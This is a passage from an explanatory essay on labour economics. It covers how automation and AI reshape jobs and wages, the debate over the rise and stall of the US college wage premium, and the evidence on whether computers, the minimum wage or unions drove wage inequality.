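Firms can also move tasks between jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a labour market in which a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so easy tasks in an expert's job use up expensive time. Handing them to someone else also takes time, because the other person must work out what has already happened. For example, if a lawyer on $100 an hour spends an hour filing, a clerk on $25 an hour could do it in the same time, but handing it over saves money only if the clerk needs less than three hours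 to catch up on the case. An AI summary that cuts the catching-up from four hours to one would move the filing to the clerk without automating any of it.

In this model, automation splits a job if the machine has standard interfaces, which let different people work on either side of it. It tends to widen a job if running the machine takes knowledge that the jobholder already has. A hospital whose software reads scans could have radiologists both consult with patients and supervise the software, or it could hire a specialist to supervise it. Both outcomes occurred at Cabot Bank in the 1990s, when one department split its jobs and the other merged them. Rules that keep an expert's tasks together do not necessarily protect other staff, because the expert's job can survive while the junior job that used to include the automated task disappears. A study that compares fixed occupations over time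 can miss many of these changes.

### Weak links

Similar limits apply to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask how much output would grow if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities. Their answer depends on the share of spending that goes to those tasks, *s*, and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. When σ is below one, output depends on the sum of two terms, one for the automated tasks and one for the rest, each raised to the negative power (σ − 1)/σ. Unlimited output of the automated tasks reduces their term to zero, which leaves a fraction 1 − *s* of the original sum. Converting that back into output multiplies it by

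(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent. The table's row for cognitive work uses Jones and Tonetti's assumption that such work accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. The last row shows the result of their formula if Amodei's 90 percent held for all spending.

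| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of all spending | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The results are very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline and cite the history of computers as evidence that σ is below one. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as expected when more of one input cannot easily replace the others.

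The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, so in this calculation people who used to write software add nothing elsewhere. If all the workers and equipment no longer needed for software were equally useful in other tasks, the 2 percent gain would become about 4 percent. The difference could be much larger for cognitive work, although few office workers could switch to nursing or wiring houses at short notice.

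When a job has weak links, improving a machine raises output by less than in the O-ring formula, where doubling the machine's quality always doubles output. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Similarly, if AI writes all of a researcher's code, the rest of the job still limits how much faster the research goes.

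The limit on output keeps labour valuable. As the automated tasks become plentiful, spending shifts towards the scarce tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti find that if some tasks always need people, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, leaving almost all income to labour. If machines can do every task, labour's share falls to zero instead.

### When no task needs people

Restrepo has analysed the case in which computers can do everything. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, presents it by comparing two production formulas. With a single group of workers, they are

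before: Y = Q^(1 − α) × L^α

after: Y = A × (Q + κL)

While some tasks still need people, the wage is αY/L, where α is their share of all tasks, Y is output and L is labour. The wage therefore grows in step with output per worker. More computing makes the tasks that computers cannot do more valuable.

Under the "after" formula, one more worker adds Aκ, the value of the computing that the worker saves. If it takes $3 of computing to do an hour of a clerk's work, no employer will pay the clerk more than $3 an hour. Wages can still be high, since some work may take a lot of computing to replace, but they no longer rise as the economy adds computers. If computing produces nine times as much as people do, labour's share of income is 10 percent. If computing then grows tenfold, labour's share falls to about 1 percent.

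The lawyer's case ends the same way. As the machines' quality approaches 1, she saves her firm only the rent on the second machine. In Caselli and Manning's example, the wage fell to zero because the robots became free. Here computing stays scarce, so people's work keeps some value.

### What to look for in a job

Automation's effect on a worker depends mainly on whether the employer still needs a person for any essential task in the job. If so, pay and employment depend on whether the worker can do that task better with the time automation frees, how many other people can do it, and how much more customers will buy. If not, the cost of the machine limits the wage, however skilled the worker is.

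Imas adds that employers have more reason to automate jobs made up of few tasks. Suppose a company pays 100 drivers $70,000 a year each, and a $10 million system could do the driving. If driving is the whole job, the system saves $7 million a year and pays for itself in about 17 months. If the system took over only a twentieth of each worker's job, it would save at most $350,000 a year and take almost 29 years to pay for itself.

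On these grounds Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although AI exposure scores usually rank consultants as more exposed. Consultants do research, analysis, presentations and client work, so software that takes over the analysis may leave them more time for clients. Drivers mostly drive, while other people handle loading and logistics, and companies such as Aurora and Kodiak already run autonomous trucks on limited routes. But software can also take over more of a consultant's tasks. Once it does nineteen out of twenty, automating the last one saves the whole salary, so employers have the most reason to automate it just when the consultant may be at their most productive.

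## The college premium: did demand for educated workers outrun supply?

A management consultant and a truck driver differ in schooling as well as in the number of tasks their jobs contain. Economists who think that technology has favoured educated workers rely mainly on the college premium. Their argument runs as follows:

1. College graduates became more plentiful relative to other workers.
2. Their relative wage rose anyway.
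3. Employers' relative demand for graduates must therefore have grown faster than the supply.
4. New technology, chiefly computers, caused that growth in demand.

The claim about computers needs evidence of its own. Figures on wages and hours of work are enough to test the rest.

College graduates' share of the US workforce rose from 6.4 percent in 1940 to 29.7 percent in 2000, according to Autor (2026) in *The Canonical Model of Skill Differentials*. Their relative wage also rose, though not steadily. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) calculate in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* that full-time workers with a college degree earned 47 percent more per week than high school graduates in 1961 and 75 percent more in 2023. Most of the increase came between 1980 and 2000, when, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?*, the premium rose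 from 39 to 79 percent. The premium fell in the 1970s and has hardly grown since 2000, so a good explanation has to account for those years too.

### The race between education and technology

In the mid-1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the premium as the outcome of two opposing forces, with technology raising the demand for educated workers and wider access to schooling raising their supply. Economists now call this a race between technology and schooling. The premium rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster.

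The usual model of the race has only two kinds of worker, graduates (H) and everyone else (L). Autor (2018), in *Comment on "Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium"*, writes output as

Y = [(A_L × L)^((σ − 1)/σ) + (A_H × H)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

A_H and A_L measure how productive each group is. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers, not between tasks. If competition makes each group's wage equal to what one more worker adds to output, the relative wage is

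ln(w_H / w_L) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(A_H / A_L) − (1/σ) × ln(H / L)

The last term is the education side of the race. A larger supply of graduates always lowers their relative wage, though by less when σ is high. The term with A_H / A_L is the technology side. A rise in this ratio raises the premium only if σ is above one, and lowers it if σ is below one. For example, if each lawyer's current caseload requires exactly one clerk, software that lets each lawyer handle twice as many cases would double the number of clerks needed per lawyer. Clerks would become scarce and their relative pay would rise. Nearly all estimates of σ for graduates and non-graduates are above one.

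Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, work through the standard case, in which the elasticity of substitution between graduates and non-graduates (σ) is 1.5. If the number of graduates per non-graduate rises by 10 percent, graduates' relative wage falls by about 6.6 percent. Graduates who earned 1.5 times as much as others would then earn 1.4 times as much.

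If relative supply and relative wages both rise, relative demand must have risen whatever the value of σ, but σ determines by how much. Suppose the number of graduates per non-graduate doubles while graduates' wages rise from 1.5 to 1.75 times those of non-graduates.

| Elasticity of substitution | Relative wage if demand had not changed | Rise in relative wage due to demand | Rise in graduates' relative productivity needed |
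|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 85% | 6.4 times |
| 2 | 1.06 | 65% | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 1.31 | 34% | 1.4 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers is 1.5, the extra supply alone would have left graduates earning less than other workers, so technology would need to have raised demand for graduates a great deal to explain the premium. At an elasticity of 5, a much smaller rise would be enough. Most later disputes about the college premium are ultimately about the size of this elasticity.

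### Katz and Murphy's test

Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy took the model to American survey data for 1963 to 1987 in a paper of 1992. They could observe wages and hours but not A_H / A_L, so they assumed that technology raised relative demand at a constant rate. That leaves a regression of the relative wage on relative supply and the passage of time. Autor's slides reproduce the result:

ln(w_H / w_L) = −0.709 × ln(H / L) + 0.033 × years + constant

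The supply of college graduates relative to other workers grew by about 4.5 percent a year, which by this estimate lowered their relative wage by 3.2 percent a year. Growing demand raised it by 3.3 percent a year, so the college premium had almost no trend over the whole period.

The college premium swung widely, and uneven supply accounts for much of the movement. Graduate numbers grew unusually fast from 1971 to about 1979, when the premium fell, and unusually slowly in the 1980s, when it rose. On this reading, the premium rose in the 1980s because demand kept growing at its old rate while growth in supply slowed, which explains the rise without a sudden burst of technology.

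The estimate implies an elasticity of 1.41, but it is imprecise. Moving the coefficient two standard errors in either direction gives elasticities from 1.0 to 2.4, and the equation accounts for only about half of the variation in the premium. Katz and Murphy themselves were "somewhat skeptical" of estimates from 25 yearly observations that were not independent of one another.

They also had to assume that the premium did not affect supply. If a high premium draws more people into college, the regression understates how much an increase in graduates lowers wages and so overstates the elasticity. Autor considers the assumption reasonable over a few years, since people choose their schooling well before they start work, but not over decades. Evidence from India supports the view that a larger supply of educated workers lowers the premium. Deming (2023), in *Multidimensional Human Capital and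 the Wage Structure*, describes Khanna's study of a programme that expanded public schooling in half of the country's regions. The expansion reduced the skill premium by about 35 percent relative to what small-scale estimates would suggest.

In their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz estimated the model on American data going back to 1915. The model follows the premium well over most of the century, as Deming recounts, but predicts too high a premium in the 1940s and the 1970s. Goldin and Katz attribute both misses to unions, wage-setting policies and other institutions. A later version by Autor, Goldin and Katz covers 1914 to 2017 and gives an elasticity of about 1.6. But only four of its 59 observations come from before 1963, and the fit depends on letting demand growth speed up around the middle of the century and slow down after 1992.

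### Is "demand" just whatever is left over?

Researchers in these studies infer relative demand from the part of the college premium that supply does not explain. Card and DiNardo therefore object that researchers can always claim skill-biased technological change when wages and supply fail to move in opposite directions. To test the idea, they say, researchers need separate evidence on how fast technology changed and which workers it helped.

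The leftover can also include effects other than technology. The American minimum wage fell sharply in real terms during the 1980s, while the premium was rising. If the minimum wage had been holding up the pay of less educated workers, its decline would have raised the premium even with no change in demand. The model assumes that competition alone sets wages, so that increase would be counted as a rise in demand.

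Autor's 2018 comment gives a partial answer by calculating the demand shift needed to explain the premium in each year from 1963 to 1992, using an elasticity of 1.59. The premium rose for about ten years, fell for nine and then climbed steeply, yet the implied demand series is almost a straight line. Autor stresses that this linearity is "in no sense mechanical", but it is somewhat less surprising because he got 1.59 by fitting a straight trend to the same years. Still, adjusting one number could not straighten just any series, so the result is good evidence that supply drove the swings in the premium. It is little help in explaining the steady shift in demand, because anything that favoured graduates at a steady pace would produce the same line.

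### The forecasts fail after 1992

The model does more than restate the data, because it made forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Autor projected the premium forward from his 1963–92 estimates, using the actual supply of graduates. The model predicted a rise of 30.4 log points between 1992 and 2012, or about 36 percent in the relative wage, but the actual rise was 11.6 log points. (A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, close to one percent when changes are small.) In a similar exercise by Bengali and colleagues, the old model overpredicts the premium by about 25 log points in 2023.

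Re-estimating the equation on later data does not solve the problem. Using data for 1963 to 2012 and a single trend, Autor gets an elasticity of 3.3, more than twice Katz and Murphy's figure. In *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021) find that data for 1988 to 2008 give a coefficient with the wrong sign, which would imply that a larger supply of graduates raised their pay.

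Economists usually fix the model by allowing growth in demand for graduates to slow in 1992. In Autor's estimate, that growth then drops from 2.80 to 1.84 log points a year, and the model fits again. He concedes that this is "simple reverse engineering". Economists added the slowdown to fit the data, and no theory had predicted it. The timing is also hard to explain, because companies were rapidly buying computers in the 1990s. If computers drove the demand for graduates, that demand should have grown faster.

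### Graduates may not be the same workers

Katz and Murphy's method treats a 30-year-old graduate in 2000 as supplying the same amount of skill as one in 1965. That is a strong assumption, given how much colleges and their students changed in between. If graduates became more capable relative to other workers, the premium would rise even if the price of a given amount of skill stayed the same.

Bowlus and colleagues separate the price of skill from its quantity by looking at men near the end of their careers, who have mostly stopped acquiring skills. If a group of college graduates earns $40 an hour at 55 and $41 at 56, and has learned nothing new, the price of college graduates' skill has risen by 2.5 percent. Dividing college graduates' total pay by that price gives the amount of skill they supply. Repeating the calculation for high school graduates and comparing the results gives the relative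 price and supply of the two groups' skills.

With these measures, and with a demand trend that can shift at recessions or follow investment in information technology, the elasticity is estimated at around 5 rather than 1.5. The premium rose by about 23 log points between 1980 and 2000. Technology added an estimated 20 points, the improving skills of graduates relative to other workers added about 15, and extra supply subtracted 12. Technology still mattered a good deal, but the standard method had also attributed to it the effect of changes in the workers themselves.

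The timing across age groups fits this account. The premium rose first among workers with five years' experience. It stopped rising around 1990 for that group, around 2000 for those with 15 years' experience, and around 2010 for those with 25. This pattern would arise if particular generations of graduates were more skilled and kept that advantage as they aged.

The elasticity of 5 is less secure. With simpler demand trends, the same measures of skill give values from about 2.3 to 7.9. In the version with recession shifts, the range within two standard errors is 2.8 to 29. Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, also allow skill to change between generations, but estimate an elasticity of only about 2. In their model, people choose whether to attend college and how much to learn at work. They agree with Bowlus and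 colleagues that changes in workers' skills explain more of the premium than changes in the price of skill. But they find that recent generations have become less skilled, and that since 2000 the skills of non-graduates have declined faster than those of graduates. By contrast, Deming cites a study by Carneiro and Lee in which falling average productivity among graduates lowered the premium by about 6 percentage points between 1960 and 2000. The size of the correction for skill is therefore uncertain, and its direction may be too.

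Other evidence favours a high elasticity over long periods. Deming reports about 4 from comparisons of schooling and wages across countries, and 5 to 8 from the wage gains of migrants. He suggests that substitution may take time, as firms reorganise around the workers available. Katz and Murphy's low figure would then describe a period before firms had adjusted.

A calculation in the Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) makes an elasticity of substitution of 1.5 between graduates and non-graduates look implausible. At that elasticity, the productivity of American graduates relative to non-graduates must have risen 48-fold since 1963. This would imply either that output should have grown to about six times its actual level or that non-graduates lost about 85 percent of their productivity. At an elasticity of 5, graduates' relative productivity only doubled.

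But the 48-fold figure depends on treating technology as multiplying what each worker can do. Card and DiNardo's version of the production function also has a weight on each group's work, and technology can shift weight from one group to the other, as when robots take over factory tasks. The same demand shift then requires the weight on graduates' work, relative to that on other workers' work, to rise only about 3.6-fold. Someone who accepts the task model can therefore keep a fairly low elasticity without having to believe that graduates became 48 times as productive.

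The third step of the argument holds whether the elasticity is 1.5, 2 or 5, because relative demand for graduates grew during the late twentieth century in each case. But the amount left to attribute to computers is several times larger at an elasticity of 1.5 than at 5.

### Did demand slow down after 2000?

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argue that demand for skill began to fall around 2000. In their account, firms needed many graduates while installing information technology and fewer once it was in place. This fits well with the steep fall in American investment in computers and software as a share of GDP after 1999. Many graduates also took jobs that people without degrees used to do.

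Autor replies that demand for graduates can grow even when the premium is flat. The supply of graduates relative to other workers grew by 1.79 log points a year from 1982 to 2004, then by 2.61 a year until 2012. He estimates that if supply had kept growing at the slower rate, the premium would have risen by 5.5 log points between 2004 and 2012, instead of 1.7. He finds that the slowdown in demand that began in 1992 continued through 2000 without a new break.

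This reply depends heavily on his elasticity of 1.59. The extra supply after 2004 totals about 6.6 log points over eight years, which lowers the premium by about 4 points at that elasticity but by only 1.3 at an elasticity of 5. If graduates and non-graduates are close substitutes, supply cannot explain why the premium stalled, so weaker demand must. Assuming an elasticity of 5, the Cleveland Fed finds that the relative productivity of graduates stopped growing in about 2000. If it stays flat while the number of graduates keeps growing, the premium over all non-graduates would fall from 89 to 76 percent by 2042.

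Bengali and colleagues, who let the elasticity change over time, also attribute most of the stagnation to demand. They estimate that the elasticity rose from about 2.5 before 1997 to about 6 afterwards, and that demand growth slowed and then turned negative shortly after 2000. Rising supply, especially of women with degrees, played a smaller part. As a rough check, they find that online job advertisements have shifted away from graduates since 2010.

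Bowlus and colleagues agree with Beaudry, Green and Sand about when the slowdown began but not about how long it lasted. They find no slowdown in the 1990s, a marked one after the 2001 recession, and a recovery after the 2008 recession. Beaudry, Green and Sand's study did not cover the recovery, so they may have mistaken a temporary slowdown for a permanent reversal.

The ageing of technologies could explain both the boom in the college premium and its end. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, use text data to show that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first and fewer of them as they age. New technologies appeared faster from the 1970s until the pace slowed in the 2000s. In their model, this pattern raises the college premium by 32 percent, and the rise begins to reverse in the 2010s. The model also explains why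 the premium rose first for younger workers, without relying on differences in ability between generations.

### The premium since the pandemic

The premium fell after the pandemic, although researchers disagree about how far. In *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*, Bengali, Sander and colleagues (2023) trace the fall to faster wage growth among high school graduates, possibly because of a labour shortage, rather than to weaker growth among college graduates. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao later used weekly pay calculated from annual earnings and found a slight increase in the premium between the pandemic and 2023.

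The newest figures show the college premium falling from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). If these are logarithms, as is usual in this literature, graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than other workers to about 78 percent more. By their accounting, relative demand for graduates has also fallen, the first sustained fall in a series that goes back to 1914.

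How surprising the drop is depends on the elasticity. If demand had stayed constant, relative supply would have had to grow by about 1.9 percent a year to produce the drop at an elasticity of 1.5, which is slower than it grew between 2004 and 2012. At an elasticity of 5, it would have had to grow by 6.4 percent a year, faster than during the great expansion of the 1960s and 1970s.

Azar and colleagues also find that wages have grown more slowly since 2022 in occupations more exposed to generative AI, where graduates are overrepresented. That pattern would account for about 28 percent of the fall in the premium. They describe it as noncausal, and a Marginal Revolution post that includes the abstract expresses doubt that AI is driving the change. Even if AI caused all of that 28 percent, nearly three-quarters of the fall would have some other cause.

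## Did computers cause the rise in wage inequality?

The last step of the skill-bias argument is that computers caused the growth in demand for graduates. For several years, the main direct evidence came from comparing people who used a computer at work with people who did not.

### A premium for computers, and for pencils

Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (working paper 1991, published 1993) used the US government's monthly household survey, which asked people in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer directly at work. In 1989 those who did earned 38 percent more an hour than those who did not. Much of that gap reflected other differences between the two groups, such as education, since college graduates were twice as likely as high school graduates to use a computer. Adjusting for schooling, experience, sex, union status and a few other characteristics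 reduced the gap to 21 percent. Adjusting for 44 occupations as well reduced it to 14 percent, and adding 48 industries reduced it to 11 percent.

Computer users may have earned more because employers gave computers to their better workers. Krueger tried to rule this out in several ways. People who used a computer only at home earned about 7 percent more than those who used none, while people who used one only at work earned about 18 percent more. If computer use were just a sign of ability, he reasoned, the two figures should have been similar. Among secretaries, those who used computers earned 9 percent more than those who did not. Temporary employment agencies he telephoned in four cities quoted an average of $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without. The share of workers using computers also grew from 25 to 37 percent between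 1984 and 1989. This should have made the typical user less exceptional and lowered the premium, but the premium rose slightly.

Krueger then calculated how much of the growing reward for schooling the spread of computers could explain. Between 1984 and 1989, the extra hourly pay associated with another year of schooling rose from 7.6 to 8.6 percent. Among people with the same computer use, it rose only from 6.9 to 7.5 percent. By this calculation, computers accounted for 37 percent of the increase, or about half if the computer premium is allowed to be larger for more educated workers.

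DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, made the same comparison with three large German surveys that also covered other tools. German computer users earned a premium very similar to the American one. But people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils at work, or who worked sitting down, also earned large premiums. Almost every worker can use a pencil, so that skill can't explain the pencil premium.

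Suppose an insurance company pays its claims assessors $30 an hour and its porters $20, and only the assessors have desks, pencils and computers. If a survey does not record what makes the assessors more valuable than porters with the same schooling, a regression will show a wage premium for whichever of these items it includes. This is a selection problem, and some of Krueger's results look like examples of it. The computer use with the highest premium in 1989 was e-mail, which he attributed to its popularity with senior executives. By his estimates, using a computer was worth as much as two and a half years of schooling, which is a lot for a skill that most of the temporary agencies in his survey taught secretaries before placing them, nearly always at the agency's expense. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, likewise finds from other data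 that estimates of the premium are too high.

Spitz-Oener (2007) writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on computer use and wages effectively stopped after the pencil study. But the pencil study undermines only one way of measuring the effect of computers. If computers make graduates in general more productive, employers will compete for them and bid up the pay of all graduates, including those who don't use computers. A comparison of users with equally skilled non-users would then find no premium, even if computers had greatly increased inequality. Card and DiNardo make the same point about the hypothesis they criticise. Krueger's figure of a third to a half is harder to defend, because he treats the whole premium as caused by computers.

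### Inequality rose early

Krueger's data are also limited because they begin in 1984. By then, according to Card and DiNardo's figures, about three-quarters of the rise in wage inequality between 1979 and 1999 had already taken place, only three years after IBM introduced its personal computer. In 1979 a worker at the 90th percentile of hourly wages, meaning someone who earned more than 90 percent of workers, made about 3.5 times as much as one at the 10th percentile. The ratio was 4.2 in 1989 and 4.1 in 1999.

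The share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 37 percent in 1989 and 50 percent in 1997. The number of machines connected to the internet rose from about 1 million in 1992 to 100 million in 2000. If computers drove wage inequality, inequality should have kept growing in the 1990s.

The mismatch in timing is less conclusive than it looks, because nobody surveyed computer use before 1984. A quarter of workers already used a computer by then, so adoption may have been very rapid in the early 1980s. Card and DiNardo also cite an estimate that a third of American workers in 1971 were employed at sites with access to a mainframe. Firms may also take years to reorganise around a new machine, but that delay would put the effect on wages later, when inequality was stable. Some economists have defended the computer explanation by proposing that computers favoured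 skilled workers less in the 1990s than in the early 1980s. No one has measured this change separately, so Card and DiNardo's objection to inferring technology from wages applies here too.

The wage data are also uncertain. One government survey of annual earnings shows inequality rising by up to 5 percent in the 1990s. The size of the rise depends on how researchers estimate the highest salaries, because the published files cap them. Card and DiNardo prefer a survey of current hourly and weekly pay, which shows almost no change in inequality over the same period. In both surveys, the growth of inequality slows sharply after the mid-1980s.

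A related objection is that American productivity did not speed up in the early 1980s, when computers were supposedly transforming pay. Krueger had already argued that if computers made their users 10 to 15 percent more productive, and about 35 percent of workers used them, output per worker would rise by only 3.5 to 5.3 percent in total. Spread over a decade or more, that gain would be easy to miss. Card and DiNardo themselves see the productivity figures as a puzzle for the hypothesis, but not necessarily a contradiction of it.

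### Which groups gained

Card and DiNardo also check whether the groups that gained were the ones predicted to gain. They distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the computer-use version, technology raises the relative pay of groups that use computers more. In the rising-skill-price version, it raises the pay for every kind of skill, including abilities that surveys don't record, so the relative pay of groups that already earn more rises.

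| Wage gap | Computer-use version predicts | Rising-skill-price version predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men over women, all workers | Narrower | Wider | Narrower |
| Men over women, graduates | Wider | Wider | Narrower |
| White over black workers | Wider | Wider | Little change after 1980 |
| Graduates over high school graduates, younger workers | Wider | Wider | Much wider |
| Graduates over high school graduates, older workers | Wider | Wider | Slightly wider |
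| Science over humanities graduates, 1980s | Wider | Wider | Narrower |

The wage gap between men and women closed by about 15 percentage points between 1980 and 1992. This is a serious problem for the rising-skill-price version, which treats part of women's lower pay as a lower level of unrecorded skill. The computer-use version seems to fit the overall trend better, since 29 percent of women and 21 percent of men used a computer at work in 1984, but it does not fit the pattern by education. Among high school graduates, women were twice as likely as men to use a computer at work, while among college graduates men were slightly more likely to, yet the wage gap closed by similar amounts in both groups.

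The growth in women's lead over men in computer use was also too small to explain the narrowing of the gender pay gap. That lead grew by less than 5 percentage points between 1984 and 1997. Even if using a computer raised wages by about 20 percent, as Krueger estimated, this would have narrowed the gap by only about 1 percent. Card and DiNardo reasonably conclude that something specific to women explains their gains. Technology may still have acted to widen the gap, but with a weaker effect.

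By the same arithmetic, the racial pay gap is weaker evidence against the computer explanation than it first appears. White workers' lead in computer use grew by about 4 points over the same years, which would have widened the pay gap by less than 1 percent, a change small enough that other influences could easily hide it. The trend in the gap is also disputed. Card and DiNardo find that it was roughly stable through the 1980s, after a large fall in the 1970s, but Krueger finds that the gap between otherwise similar black and white workers grew from about 10 to 13 percent between 1984 and 1989.

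Differences by age are harder to explain. Between 1975 and 1999 the college premium nearly doubled for men aged 26 to 35 but rose by only a few percentage points for men aged 45 to 60. The rising-skill-price version does not explain this difference, and the computer-use version offers only a partial explanation. In 1989 young male college graduates were 3.1 times as likely as young male high school graduates to use a computer, compared with 2.5 times among older men. By 1997, however, this difference between age groups had shrunk, while the difference in their college premiums had grown. Among women, college graduates' lead in computer use was about the same at every age, yet the premium rose more for the young.

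Card and DiNardo favour an explanation based on supply, from a 2001 study by Card and Thomas Lemieux. If older and younger graduates are imperfect substitutes, a generation with relatively few graduates will have a high graduate wage premium throughout its working life. Growth in the number of graduates slowed for the generations that entered work from the late 1970s, and those generations have had high premiums ever since. Once Card and Lemieux allow for this, the return to education in the mid-1990s is about the same as in the mid-1970s. Their result is compatible with steady growth in demand for graduates and leaves little for an acceleration in technology to explain.

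The most surprising item on the list is that starting salaries in computer science and electrical engineering fell relative to those in the humanities and social sciences during the 1980s, just as personal computers were arriving in offices. But demand for computer specialists need not rise with demand for people who can use computers, and a rush of students into computing could have lowered salaries even as demand grew. The fall is therefore some evidence against both versions of the hypothesis, but it doesn't refute either.

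Card and DiNardo argue against the claim that technology alone explains the changes in pay, but they accept that it probably had some effect. Pay gaps that moved contrary to the technology explanation are strong evidence against technology as the only cause, but much weaker evidence against it as one of several causes.

### The minimum wage and unions

Card and DiNardo's main alternative to computers as an explanation for the jump in inequality in the early 1980s is the fall in the real value of the federal minimum wage. In 1979 the most common hourly wage among women with a high school education was $2.90, exactly the minimum. Over the next five years consumer prices rose by 48 percent and the minimum by only 15 percent, so it lost about 22 percent of its purchasing power. Employers could then let the lowest wages fall further behind the rest.

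In a regression, the real minimum wage alone accounts for over 90 percent of the variation in the gap between the 90th and 10th wage percentiles from 1973 to 2000. Inequality also grew more among women, who were more likely to be paid near the minimum. In Card and DiNardo's figures, the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile rose from about 2.6 to 3.7 for women between 1979 and 1989, and from 3.4 to 4.1 for men. But the close fit between the two national series is weak evidence of cause, because each made one large movement and anything else that changed in the early 1980s would fit too.

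Comparisons between states are more informative, because the same federal minimum matters more where wages are low. David Lee used this approach in 1999 and concluded that the falling minimum explained nearly all of the rise in overall inequality during the 1980s. *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality* (Autor, Manning and Smith, 2016) uses more years of data and finds a substantially smaller effect. In an earlier version from 2010, the effect is typically less than half the size of previous estimates, and close to zero for men.

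One reason for the difference is a statistical bias. If a survey happens to overstate the median wage in one state, both the minimum wage and the pay of the worst-paid workers there will look low relative to the median. The two will appear connected even if the minimum wage has no effect. Correcting for this bias lowers the estimated effect of the minimum wage but does not eliminate it. Autor, Manning and Smith conclude that most of the growth in inequality at the bottom came from other changes in pay.

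Card and DiNardo also list one other institution, unions, along with the recession of 1982, but they don't estimate the effect of either separately. Krueger's results suggest how unions might matter. The premium for using a computer was 20 percent among non-union workers but only 8 percent among union members, which he attributes to unions narrowing pay differences between skills. As union membership declined, this narrowing applied to fewer workers. An earlier study by DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Lemieux found that institutions, taken together, were the most important influence on inequality in the 1980s, though they accounted for less than half of its rise.

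### Inequality above and below the middle

The minimum wage can hardly affect pay in the top half of the wage distribution. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008), in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, therefore split the gap between high and low earners at the median. In the lower half, between the 10th and 50th percentiles, inequality rose quickly in the early 1980s and stopped rising after 1987. On one measure, it fell slightly among men. In the upper half, between the 50th and 90th percentiles, men's inequality grew by about 1 percent a year from 1980 to 2005, almost without interruption.

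This explains why Card and DiNardo found so little change in the 1990s. Their measure compared the top of the wage distribution with the bottom, so it combined a lower half where inequality had stopped growing with an upper half where it was still growing. Autor, Katz and Kearney agree that inequality in the lower half grew in a single episode, and that the falling minimum wage contributed to it. But about 80 percent of the increase in inequality among men between 1980 and 2005 was above the median. Even if the minimum wage explained all of the increase below the median, it would account for only about a fifth of the total.

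Pay by education followed a similar pattern. From 1979 to 2005, the gap between men with postgraduate degrees and men with only a high school education widened by 43 log points, or about 54 percent, and it grew throughout the period. The gap between men with only a four-year degree and high school graduates grew quickly until 1987 and more slowly afterwards. An explanation confined to the early 1980s cannot account for the continued gains of lawyers, doctors and other highly educated workers.

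A lasting shift in demand explains the rise in upper-half wage inequality better than a one-time fall in the minimum wage does. But the steady growth of that inequality does not show that computers in particular were the cause. It grew at much the same pace when a quarter of workers used a computer as when half of them did, and any other steady influence on high salaries would produce the same pattern.

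### How much is left for computers

The best argument that computers caused the rise in wage inequality comes from comparing industries. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998) find that most of the growth in relative demand for graduates since 1970 came from industries increasing the share of graduates in their workforces, and much less from the expansion of industries that already employed many. This is what one would expect if firms everywhere were changing how they worked. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the spread of computers may explain as much as 30 to 50 percent of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970.

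Demand for graduates had been growing strongly since at least 1940, long before any office had a computer, and the estimate applies only to the later acceleration. Firms can also raise their share of graduates by sending factory work abroad or contracting out cleaning and catering. *Computers and the Wage Structure* points out that these changes are hard to separate from automation.

Demand for graduates explains only part of the rise in wage inequality. Card and DiNardo's figures imply that a little over half of the growth in the variance of men's wages during the 1980s was between groups with different education, experience and race. The rest was among men who were alike in all three. Computers might also have widened these gaps by raising pay for abilities that surveys don't measure, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

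Computers therefore probably raised the demand for graduates, and with it some of the inequality in the upper half of the distribution. The minimum wage is a better explanation than computers for at least part of the sudden fall in the lowest earners' relative pay in the early 1980s. A technology that simply helps people more the more skilled they are also can't explain why, after 1987, low earners stopped losing ground to the middle while high earners kept pulling away. Autor, Katz and Kearney instead propose that computers help highly educated workers, replace people in the middle who do routine work, and have less effect on manual jobs at the bottom.

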